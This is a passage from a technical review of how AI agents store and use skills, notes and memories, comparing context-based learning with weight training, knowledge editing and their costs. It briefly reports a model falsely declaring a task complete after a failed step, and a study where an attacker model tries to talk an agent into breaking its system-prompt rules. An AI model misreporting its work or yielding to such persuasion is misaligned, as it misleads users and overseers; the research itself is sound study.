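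| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2, +15.8 | 28.0, +7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0, +2.4 | 42.4, +3.6 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2, +2.8 | 54.0, +3.2 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2, +2.6 | 61.0, +3.6 | 96% | 76% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-strength models gain most and that the strongest gain less because they have less room to improve. This pattern is clear on SWE-bench. On MCP-Atlas, Opus and GPT-OSS-120B each turned about a tenth of their failures into successes, so Opus gained less because it had fewer failures left. On SkillsBench, Haiku gained the most, at 15.1 points, and Opus gained 5.8, more than Sonnet did. Taking the best result from three editors also inflates the small gains. Haiku's 2.4-point gain on SWE-bench came from one editor, and its score fell slightly with the other two.

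The weakest model had the most room to improve but improved little. In one graphics task, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the request to load it in the same message as its plan. The harness accepted a load request only in a message of its own, so the skill never entered the context. A more tolerant harness might have prevented that failure without changing the model. In another task, the loaded skill listed several text-to-speech methods to try in order. The first failed because a file was missing, and the model declared the task complete without trying the others or producing a valid recording.

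Models also follow a loaded skill less closely as a run goes on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how closely each run kept to its skill. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. Sonnet rated the runs without the models' names, but it may still favour the way other Claude models work.

### Newer models load more and still skip steps

*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) tested eight more recent models on 177 tasks with 79 real skills. An agent saw only a skill's name and a short description, and had to open the file to read the rest. In Anthropic's harness Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill in 97% of runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 each opened it in only 32%. In OpenAI's harness Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 65% of runs and GLM-5.1 in 71%, so a low loading rate can result from the harness as well as the model.

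After opening the skill, no model completed more than 64% of the skill's required steps, weighted by importance. When Han and colleagues put the whole skill in the context from the start, more agents used it, but those that would have opened it anyway followed it about as well as before. So when strong current models fail to benefit from a skill, it is mostly because they don't apply it well.

Following a skill poorly may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in which an agent opened the skill and paired each with a run of the same model on the same task without any skills. When the agent followed the skill poorly, it completed less of the task than in the paired run. They suggest that such an agent commits to the skill's tools or format but then doesn't finish the procedure. Part of the effect could be luck, because a run that goes wrong for an unrelated reason will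 score badly on both following the skill and completing the task.

Ordering the agent to use skills more often has a drawback too. On 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but didn't need the skill, the models that were best at using relevant skills tended to be worse at ignoring irrelevant ones.

### Puzzles that come back

An agent can load a skill every time and gain nothing if the skill doesn't contain what the task needs. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested this with ARC puzzles, in which a solver must work out from examples the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. An agent met 25 puzzles eight times each, with gaps between visits. Each visit used a new grid, so old answers were useless, but the rule stayed the same.

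Feedback came out of a budget of 16 units per visit. A demonstration, meaning one more solved example, cost one unit, and so did a wrong answer, up to eight of each. An agent that bought three demonstrations and made one mistake before solving the puzzle used 4 of its 16 units, or 25%. An agent that failed used all 16. One that had kept the rule could answer for nothing. After the 200 visits, the researchers froze the store and tested the agent on 100 new grids from the same puzzles and on 100 unfamiliar puzzles. They measured the saving as

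$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

where $U$ is the average share of the budget that the agent used, and $U_0$ is the share it used when the software wiped its store before every visit. If an agent uses 30% with its store and 40% without it, $S$ is 0.25.

With GPT-6 Luna as the model, none of three public harnesses saved a measurable amount in its standard form. The logs show a different break in each:

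- hermes-agent loaded a skill on at least 174 of the 175 return visits, at each of three levels of reasoning effort. The skills mostly held general advice on method, so the agent still had to buy demonstrations to find the rule. It also ran code less often, 2.7 times per visit at low effort, against 15.4 with a wiped store.
- Prime Agent kept nothing for later visits, because in 600 sessions the agent never saved a global entry.
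- openclaw loads a central memory file in every session, but moves a memory into it only after the agent has found that memory several times by searching. No memory ever qualified.

At low effort, hermes-agent did keep some files about particular puzzles, and on 46 return visits it retrieved something about the current puzzle. It solved the puzzle on only 52% of those visits, compared with 81% of the rest. The notes may have misled it, or it may have written notes mainly about the puzzles it found hard.

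In Prime Agent, written rules helped a different model, GLM-5.3 Flash, but the harness often didn't show it the right one. The model stored a rule for every puzzle, but at the start of a visit the harness showed it only six entries, chosen before the puzzle was known. On the 40 return visits when the right rule happened to be among the six, the agent used 10.6% of its budget. On 114 others, when the rule was in the store but not on the list, it used 23.7%, close to the 24.7% it used with no store.

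Lenton and colleagues then asked the agents to save anything that might help later. With GPT-6 Luna at high effort, this produced a clear saving (0.42) only in Prime Agent. In openclaw, the agent wrote dozens of notes but almost never opened them. A more exact instruction worked in all three harnesses. It told the agents to write a Python program for the puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, save it in a folder for that puzzle, and run it first when the puzzle returned. Savings rose to between 0.62 and 0.72. The comparison runs followed the same procedure with a wiped store, so the saving came from keeping the programs and not just from solving puzzles with code.

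The instruction did not measurably help the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, even when GLM wrote the programs for it and only GLM received the instruction. When both received it, Qwen saved 0.34. In the last 50 visits, Qwen opened the right puzzle's program 30 times. The program produced the correct grid in 27 of those, but Qwen solved only 17. Twice it ran a correct program on a grid it had copied incorrectly.

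On the unfamiliar puzzles, no store produced a measurable saving with any model. A program for one rule doesn't solve puzzles with a different rule, and general building blocks didn't help either. When GLM had a library of 131 functions used to build the original puzzles' rules, it used them in fewer than a tenth of its attempts.

### When a note contradicts training

A model that has loaded and understood a note may still act on what it learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, each paired with a false statement in the context, such as the wrong director for a film. When the false statement came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered the question before seeing the statement, they repeated it 85.1% and 84.0% of the time.

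Well-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick switched from its own answer to the false one for 85% of the most obscure subjects but only 54% of the most famous. The wording of the task mattered even more. The models nearly always followed the statement when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Jeripity Venkata cites a similar result from Sun and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a plausible falsehood.

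Older experiments seemed to disagree. In one from 2021, models answered from their training about 47% of the time, while in one from 2024 they followed the context about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the text. The 2021 researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest of it still supported the old answer, while the 2024 researchers used fluent passages written to support the new one.

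Nobody has found a dependable way to control, from inside the model, whether it follows its context or its training. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) cites research that found a single internal direction controlling how much a model relies on its context. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a finding that the attention heads that favour context and those that favour training can swap roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly. For now, an operator has to rely on how and when the stored note is given to the model.

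These results come from quiz questions rather than agent runs, so applying them to a store takes some guesswork. They suggest that the log agent will readily accept a new field name, because that is an obscure fact, but may resist a house rule that contradicts common practice, such as an unusual way of calculating p95. It may also help to load the note before the model writes its plan and to delete entries that still support the old answer.

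The same willingness to follow the context makes false notes dangerous. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent, retells a case from Anthropic's research on memory. Claude, playing Pokémon, had saved a note that put a building on the wrong side of a mountain. It trusted the note, walked the wrong way and dropped off a ledge it couldn't climb back up. A later review compared the note with the record of the session and corrected it.

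When a note is in the context and the result is still wrong, the repair depends on whether the agent followed the note. If the agent's action contradicts a correct note, the operator can make the note clearer or more forceful. If the action matches a false note, more forceful wording makes things worse, and the operator has to correct the note against an independent source, such as the raw log. When the actions don't make it obvious whether the agent followed the note, the operator can test this by putting a made-up field name in a copy of the note and checking whether the agent looks for it.

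### The cost of volume

The simplest way to make sure a model gets a note is to put the whole store in the context every time. But each addition takes attention away from what is already there. An attention head's weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to the exponential of a token's score. If one important token scores 5 points higher than each of 1,000 others, its share of the attention is $e^5/(e^5 + 1000)$, or about 13%. Among 10,000 others, its share is about 1.5%. Real performance falls more gently than this because a model has many heads, and some can learn to separate the scores further.

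Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes models as having a limited "attention budget" and reports that they recall information less accurately as the context grows, some more than others. It recommends keeping the context to the smallest set of useful text and using a few typical examples instead of a long list of special cases. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), cited in *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), found that longer contexts lowered performance even when the model had retrieved the right information and the researchers had masked everything irrelevant.

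The usual remedy is to load skills on demand. The context lists only names and short descriptions, and the model opens a full skill when it needs it. This keeps long texts out of the context, but the list can still grow too long. Liu and colleagues gave three open models 82 SkillsBench tasks with the relevant skills installed, then added irrelevant ones. With none added, the models loaded 73.6% of the relevant skills. With 1,000 added, they loaded 27.4%. They rarely picked a wrong skill, but in about half of the runs they loaded none.

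An operator who watches only the success rate can miss a sharp drop in skill loading. On a smaller set of 37 tasks, the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9%, while the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

The text describing irrelevant skills reduced loading more than the length of the list did. On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the names, descriptions and file locations of the irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length, and loading recovered from 18.6% to 63.9%. Hiding only the descriptions worked about as well. Their explanation is that each description acts as one more conditional instruction ("load this if...") that the model has to track while it works. Having the agents plan their use of skills first helped, but less. In one run, GLM-5 wrote that it would load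 three skills but opened only one. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full list, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones.

How many skills are too many depends on the system. Han and colleagues saw most of the drop between 1 and 10 skills, and little change from 10 to 30. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites a sharp decline beyond roughly 64 to 128 skills.

### Always loaded, retrieved or searched for

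An operator can load a text every time, have software retrieve it before the run, or let the model search for it during the run. Loading it every time removes the first two steps of the chain, which can help a weak model more than the extra text hurts it. In one variant of the puzzle experiment, Lenton and colleagues put all 71 files that GLM had stored, about 89,000 tokens, into every request to Qwen3.5-9B. Its saving rose from 0.34 to 0.64. When GLM instead chose what to pass on, in a letter of 1,784 tokens, the saving was only 0.25. But this store covered just 25 puzzles, and few real stores would fit whole in a model's context.

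With large libraries, choosing skills in a separate step before the run works better than leaving the choice to the busy agent. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, Liu and colleagues found:

| How the agent gets its skills | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses from the full list while working | 38.6% | 1.97 million |
| Software picks the five closest in meaning | 46.5% | 0.50 million |
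| A separate model call picks up to five | 51.6% | 0.55 million |
| Software finds candidates, then a model call picks | 52.8% | 0.55 million |

With no skills, the agents solved 29.2%. When skills are chosen in advance, the agent can't load one left off the short list, even if it turns out to need it. Retrieval also often misses the right skill. Kolluru and Sportsman (2026), in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, combined matching by words with matching by meaning over 690 skills. The right skill was among the top five results for 73.5% of 117 queries.

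Searching during the run suits material that changes often or whose relevance becomes clear only as the model works. It is slower, and it depends on the model deciding to search. Claude Code combines both approaches, according to Anthropic. It loads one file of project instructions at the start and lets the model search the other files by name and content. The puzzle results suggest that this first file should include the location of the rest of the knowledge. Once their instructions named the folder, openclaw's agents, which had ignored their own notes, opened the saved programs on at least three quarters of return visits.

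### When code is safer than advice

Code is the safer choice when fixed rules determine the right answer from the input and someone can test the code on examples. It is safest when the software runs it without waiting for the model to decide whether to use it. For comparison, Lenton and colleagues built a system that stored each program that reproduced the demonstrations and ran it automatically when the puzzle came back. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote its own programs, this system saved 0.65, nearly twice as much as when Qwen had to find and run programs written by the stronger GLM.

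Advice is still better for work that needs judgement, such as deciding whether to warn about a jump in latency. For the log agent, the harness could run the parser before the model starts and put the p95 figure in the context, so the model only has to write the explanation. However, a wrong program produces the same wrong figure every morning, and the quiz experiments suggest that the model will usually accept it. The parser should therefore stop with an error instead of guessing when it doesn't recognise a format.

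## Training the weights instead

An operator may consider training the weights when an agent fails despite having the right text in its context, or when the text works but costs too much to load on every call. The pattern of failures gives some guidance on when to train, but it can't show how the system would have done if the same experience had gone into its context. That comparison requires giving one model the same tasks in the same order and varying only where it keeps what it learns, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did in November 2026.

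### The same experience in the context and in the weights

The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B and 109 tasks from four environments. The agent had to fix 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library, and do 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld. It also had to take 22 measurements in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory operated by typed commands, and repair 44 faulty SQL queries to one financial database. Tasks in the same environment have a lot in common, such as the code's layout or the database's column names, so experience with one task can help with the next.

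The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before the system learned from them, so the score depended only on what the system had learned from earlier tasks. The agent then made one or two more rounds of attempts at the same task to gain more experience, but these didn't count toward the score. Every method ran on five random orders of the tasks.

For learning in context, the software replayed whole past attempts, including the agent's actions, the environment's replies and the final grade, up to a limit of 75,776 tokens. Four versions of this method differed in whether they kept failed attempts, and in whether a full context dropped its oldest attempts or stopped accepting new ones. For learning in the weights, GRPO or SDPO trained an adapter after each round. The combined methods did both. The table gives success rates in percent, using the context method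 that did best on average, which kept only successes and stopped when full:

| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | SQL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
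| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Putting past attempts in the context raised the average by 20.6 points, while GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. Adding GRPO to the best context method raised it by another 2.2 points, but this gain is uncertain because GRPO helped in only 13 or 14 of the 20 pairings of environment and task order. When the context also held failed attempts and accepted no new ones once full, GRPO added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 pairings. But leaving the failed attempts out of that context added 5.9 points without any training, so it is probably better to clean a cluttered store before training the weights.

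GRPO alone scored higher than this context method only on the SQL tasks, by 0.4 points. The SQL environment had twice as many tasks as any other, so training may catch up when it has more to learn from. The methods also used different amounts of computing. SDPO took three training steps and had 48 attempts at each task, while GRPO took eight steps and had 32 attempts, which is still more graded attempts than most deployed agents get at one task.

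The store in these experiments was crude. It held raw records of past attempts, not skills, tools or tested notes made from them, and the software didn't select the records most relevant to each task. Long records filled the space quickly. On xarray, the version that kept failures and stopped adding records when full ended up with attempts at only about three of the 21 earlier tasks. A curated store could hold more, but it might not do better. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite a benchmark on which raw records beat purpose-built memory systems.

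### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

With past attempts in its context, the agent looked things up less often. Its searches of AppWorld's documentation fell almost to zero as the tasks went on, and it spent fewer turns searching xarray's code and surveying the laboratory. This saved effort without much risk, because the documentation and the layout of the laboratory stay the same from task to task. But the agent also skipped checks whose results depend on the task. On the database, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without having run any query.

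GRPO partly restored these checks and kept the reduction in lookups. For example, one AppWorld task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people by requesting $29.75 from each of three roommates. In one attempt with only past attempts to guide it, the agent requested $31.25 from each and submitted immediately. In another, after GRPO training as well, it requested the right amount, read the requests back and then submitted. Across 16 attempts, the agent read back its results 6% of the time without GRPO and 44% with it, and successes rose from 10 to 16.

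If attempts with checks succeed more often than the rest, GRPO makes checking more common. But SDPO's teacher may already have been given a successful attempt and not need to look anything up, so a model trained to match it may learn to skip the search too. Mirtaheri and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis.

They also don't claim that the extra checks caused the extra successes. On the last SQL task in one task order, the agent with context and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts but passed only twice, while the agent with context and SDPO never ran one and passed six times. They suggest experiments that require or block the checks. An operator could also have the harness refuse any SQL that the agent hasn't run, which is easier to try than training.

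To locate the gains, the researchers took agents that had learned with context and GRPO together and removed either the adapter or the past attempts. On the xarray tasks they had practised, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with only its adapter and 23.6% with only its past attempts. On AppWorld, agents kept most of their performance with only their past attempts, but did worse than the untrained model with only the adapter.

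### Why other comparisons disagree

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Qwen3-8B had to obey several rules in its system prompt while another model tried up to three times to talk it into breaking one, adapting its approach as it went. Over 100 such scenarios, the untrained model resisted 27.2% of the time, and 24.1% with feedback from earlier attacks in its context. After training with SDPO, it resisted 75.2% of the time, although SDPO had slightly lowered the average in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments. Two other reinforcement learning methods reached 43.9% and 49.0%.

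The tasks required different kinds of learning. The xarray agent lacked information, such as where to find a piece of code, and a past attempt could supply it. The model under attack already had the rules in its context, but needed to develop something like a habit of following them despite a persuasive message.

Fallah and colleagues' context method was also weaker. Its 20,000 tokens held the attacker's messages and the verdicts but none of the model's own replies, so the model never saw an example of a successful defence. SDPO had unusually helpful feedback. After each failure, the software gave the teacher feedback that the message had been an attack and that the system's instructions took priority, which applied to almost any scenario in the test. SDPO also kept each example available for up to 50 training updates. When the researchers reduced this to one update, its final score was 45.3%.

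Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, found that automatic prompt editing usually beat GRPO. Their editor, GEPA, runs a system on a few tasks and shows a model the records, along with any error messages or comments from the grader. The model then rewrites the prompt, and GEPA keeps the new version if it scores higher on those tasks. For its next edit, GEPA chooses among prompts that are each the best on at least one task, so a useful idea can survive in a prompt with a mediocre average. These are the results with Qwen3 8B:

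| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

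GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GEPA's lead was largest on the two benchmarks that involve searching documents. On HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to produce a query. A version that GEPA wrote for another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, includes an instruction to look for whatever the first search missed. GRPO received only a score for each attempt, so it had to find such strategies by trial and error.

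GRPO did better on AIME, but only by the equivalent of about two of the benchmark's 30 problems. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split between search and maths with the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. On search questions, harness edits alone used far fewer attempts than training to match its best result. On maths problems, harness edits achieved almost nothing until the model had some training.

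Prompt editing sometimes fails altogether. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had found no prompt better than the original. *p1* (2026) shows that prompt optimization works poorly when scores differ more between attempts with the same prompt than between prompts, because it is then hard to tell which prompt is better.

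*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests asking three questions about conflicting comparisons of training and prompt editing: which behaviours each method can produce, how efficiently it finds them, and how much information its feedback contains. Training may win only because the prompt editor missed a good prompt, and prompts may win only because the prompt editor received explanations while the training method received a number. An operator should therefore give more weight to a comparison whose task and feedback resemble their own than to the total number of wins.

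### One fact changed in both places

Suppose a popular logging library has always recorded durations in seconds, and the model learned this in its original training. Version 5 switches to milliseconds. If the log agent doesn't learn of the change, it will read a duration of 900 as fifteen minutes.

An engineer can add a note to the store: "From version 5, this library records durations in milliseconds." With the note in its context, a capable model can work out the consequences: a duration of 900 is now under a second, an alert threshold of 2 has to become 2,000, and logs from version 4 are still in seconds. The note has no effect if it isn't loaded, or if the model relies on what it learned in training instead.

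The alternative is to change the fact in the weights. In 2022 Meng and colleagues published ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats one table of weights, $W$, as a place to look facts up. A vector $k$ that represents the subject goes in, and a vector $v = Wk$ that represents what the model recalls about the subject comes out. To make the subject $k_*$ produce a new vector $v_*$, the simplest change is

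$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other subject, with vector $k$, the output shifts by the same correction multiplied by $k_*^{\top}k / k_*^{\top}k_*$, which measures how much the two subjects' vectors overlap. An overlap of 0 leaves the output unchanged, and an overlap of 0.1 adds a tenth of the correction. ROME itself uses a refined formula that changes the output less for common subjects.

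This also shows how small edits can add up to damage. A shift one tenth the size of a typical correction may not alter any answer. But after 1,000 edits, each with an overlap of about 0.1 and a correction in a random direction, the combined shift is about $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.1 \approx 3.2$ times the size of a typical correction. That could easily change what the model recalls about a subject nobody meant to edit.

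Later in 2022, Meng and colleagues' MEMIT calculated thousands of edits together and spread them over several layers. The same year, Mitchell and colleagues' SERAC instead left the original model's weights unchanged and saved corrections in a memory. One small trained model decided whether a question fell under any of the corrections, and if it did, another small model answered it. This made SERAC closer to a store with trained components than to an edit of the weights.

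It remains difficult to edit one fact without affecting others, a property called locality. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on RippleEdits, a benchmark that measures how an edit affects related facts. After single edits to the weights, the models correctly answered an average of only 41% to 65% of one set of questions about facts that should not have changed. These averages include only successful edits, which numbered from 18 to 99 out of 100 depending on the condition, so they don't support a precise ranking of the models.

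Researchers were still working on these ripple effects in 2026. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* tries to predict them, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* proposes optimizing related facts together. Both 2026 papers cite AlphaEdit, which restricts each edit to directions that leave a sample of existing knowledge undisturbed.

Ordinary training can also change a fact without changing what follows from it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. If the training text gave the name before the description, the model almost never picked the right name when given the description. It almost always picked the right name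 when the same text was in its context instead. Putting the text in context also worked better than fine-tuning for deductions about made-up categories, such as concluding from "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp" that all troff are yomp.

Lampinen and colleagues remedied this by doing the reasoning before training. They gave a model the training documents in its context and had it write rephrasings, reversals and deductions, then trained on these as well. This brought fine-tuning close to the results from having the documents in context, and in many cases above them. For the logging library, the training data would need the sentence that announces the change as well as examples about a duration of 900, alert thresholds and logs from version 4.

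Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared prompting and training as ways to teach Qwen3-8B facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They tested the model on those facts and on unchanged ones, scoring answers from 0 to 1. GEPA, which wrote the new facts into a prompt, did best on the changed facts but reached only 0.24 by the third update. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, even though the weights never changed.

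A form of self-distillation did more damage, lowering the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the only training method whose scores on changed and unchanged facts didn't move in opposite directions.

A correction in text can therefore affect unrelated questions too, especially when every question arrives with the same long prompt. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw something similar when they gave an agent past attempts from the other three environments, which improved its work on xarray but made it worse at AppWorld. Loading the library note only when the agent reads that library's logs should avoid most of this.

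### Does training cause forgetting?

Training can make a model worse at what it could do before, and so can editing a prompt. Harrington and colleagues measure this by teaching a system several subjects in turn. For each subject except the last, they subtract the system's score just after learning it from its score at the end of the sequence. Backward transfer is the average of these differences. If the log agent scores 80% on latency reports just after learning to write them, and 70% after it also learns to write security reports, its backward transfer is −10 points.

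They taught Qwen3-8B to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA improved the financial score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage because it kept rewriting the same prompt. Separate prompts for finance and biology would have prevented the loss. Self-distillation ended with all three scores at or above their starting values. The teacher in this version was the model from before the current stage, so training pulled the model back towards its earlier behaviour. That protects old skills but can hurt when the old behaviour is wrong, which may be why the same method did so badly on the Wikipedia facts.

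Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from the best score on earlier scenarios to the final score. The drop was 8.9 points with feedback in the context, 4.2 with SDPO, 5.4 with PPO and 8.3 with REINFORCE++. All the scenarios were of one kind, so these numbers don't show whether the trained model became worse at other tasks, such as programming. Mirtaheri and colleagues' main experiments didn't test general abilities either.

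Some kinds of training may do less damage. Fallah and colleagues cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who showed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it changes the model's probabilities less. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it mostly makes some existing behaviour more common, whereas supervised fine-tuning can force the model towards text it would never have written. Fallah and colleagues also cite Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights.

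Adapters help by limiting what training can change. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues found that models trained with LoRA, a type of adapter, forget less than those trained with full fine-tuning but also learn less. Sparse memory fine-tuning (Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds memory slots to the model and trains only a few of them at a time.

Training can still make a model worse. Fallah and colleagues also cite evidence from Luo and colleagues (2025) that forgetting gets worse as models get larger. The adapter that did worse than the untrained model on AppWorld was trained with reinforcement learning, although part of the problem may be that it had past attempts in its context during training but not afterwards. An operator can check for forgetting by running a fixed set of older tasks, including some unrelated to the change, after every training run and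 every edit to a shared prompt.

### What each kind of change costs

The capacity of stored text is hard to give as a single number. A store on disk can be very large, but only what fits in the context can affect a given call, and performance may fall before the context is full. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of their largest datasets because longer contexts caused interference. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that a memory accumulates noise if nobody prunes it.

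Training can be faster than people expect. In Fallah and colleagues' system, a training step took 5 to 10 seconds and ran while the agent kept working, but changing the agent's behaviour took many steps.

| | Edit to stored text | Training or editing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes effect on the next call that loads it | Needs many training steps, or one calculation for a direct edit |
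| Cost per use | Extra tokens on every call that loads the text | No extra tokens, but the operator has to run custom weights |
| Capacity | Large on disk, limited by the context on each call | Uses no context, but many changes can interfere with one another |
| Locality | Good if the text loads only for relevant tasks | Hard to confine, even for one fact |
| Consistency | The model can usually work out consequences, but only when the text is present | The change is always present, but its consequences may be missing |

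Text is also easier to inspect and to undo. For a change that works equally well in either place, the remaining question is how often the system will use it. If training costs $C$ and replaces $n$ tokens per call at a price of $p$ per token, it pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{np}$$

calls. Suppose the log agent loads 4,000 tokens of instructions on every call, input costs $1 per million tokens, and a training run that makes the instructions unnecessary costs $300. The instructions cost $0.004 per call, so training pays off after 75,000 calls. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, they cost $0.0004 per call and training pays off after 750,000. At 1,000 calls a day, that is 75 days without caching or just over two years with it.

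The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. Chen's training run, described earlier, took about 800 GPU hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost $1,600 and need 400,000 calls to break even without caching. If the instructions change every month and each change requires another training run, each run has to break even within the month.

The text may also pay for itself by shortening the agent's work. On a task of 20 calls, 4,000 extra tokens per call cost $0.08. Saving the agent eight calls of 10,000 tokens each covers that cost.

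Caching also works best on text that stays the same, because a provider can usually reuse its stored computation only up to the first point where the context differs from the previous one. Software that drops the oldest attempts from the front of the context therefore loses most of the discount each time. The context method that did best in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments stopped adding attempts once the context was full, so its text would have stayed cacheable from then on.

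All these calculations assume that the trained model does as well without the text as the old one did with it. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, however, GRPO alone succeeded on 37.0% of attempts and context alone on 49.4%. Over 1,000 tasks, GRPO alone would produce 124 more failures. If each failure takes $10 of someone's time to fix, the extra failures would cost $1,240, while including the full 75,776 tokens of past attempts in each of 20 calls per task would cost about $152 at the cached price.

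## Using both parts and moving stored knowledge into the weights

An operator who can edit the store and train the weights can use both methods together. It then helps to know what each part adds to the combined system, and whether training can replace a stored text so that the operator can stop loading it on every call.

### New rules, new weights or both

The airline repair described earlier was part of a longer experiment. After each of the two rounds of edits in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, GRPO trained an adapter for the agent, Gemma 4 12B, with the new rules in its context. At the end, the researchers combined the old and new rules with the old and new weights. They tested the four combinations on 114 retail and 50 airline tasks that they had kept out of the editing, the training and the choice of versions. Each combination attempted every task four times,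 with these results in percent:

| Version | Retail: attempts that succeeded | Retail: tasks solved four times out of four | Airline: attempts that succeeded | Airline: tasks solved four times out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.6 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 38.0 |
| New rules only | 77.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 48.0 |
| New weights only | 78.3 | 54.4 | 62.5 | 52.0 |
| Both | 85.1 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 60.0 |

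The finished system needed both parts. Removing the trained weights lowered the success rate by 7.7 points in retail (95% interval 2.6 to 12.9) and 7.0 in airline (1.0 to 13.5). Removing the rules lowered it by 6.8 points in retail (2.0 to 11.8) and 13.0 in airline (4.0 to 23.0). The retail agent's 4.8-point gain from rules alone could be chance, since its interval runs from −0.7 to 10.3. In retail, the two parts also seem to help each other. Separately they added 0 and 6.1 points to the share of tasks solved every time, and together they added 18.4. But the interval for the gain beyond the sum of their separate effects just includes zero, and no such gain appeared in airline.

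The researchers then grouped the tasks by how often the original system had solved them:

| Tasks the original system solved | Number of tasks | New rules only | New weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, never | 8 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 68.8 |
| Retail, one to three times | 51 | 72.1 | 68.6 | 77.5 |
| Retail, every time | 55 | 87.3 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| Airline, never | 15 | 26.7 | 5.0 | 43.3 |
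| Airline, one to three times | 16 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| Airline, every time | 19 | 93.4 | 98.7 | 94.7 |

On the airline tasks that the original system never solved, the rules scored 21.7 points higher than the weights (8.3 to 36.7). However, 14 of those 15 tasks depend on parts of the policy that the researchers had separated when they split it into skills, so the rules largely made up for that split. The original system never solved eight of the retail tasks, which is too few for a reliable comparison. When the researchers sorted the retail tasks by two of the original attempts instead of four, more tasks counted as never solved, and the rules led by only 4 to 7 points.

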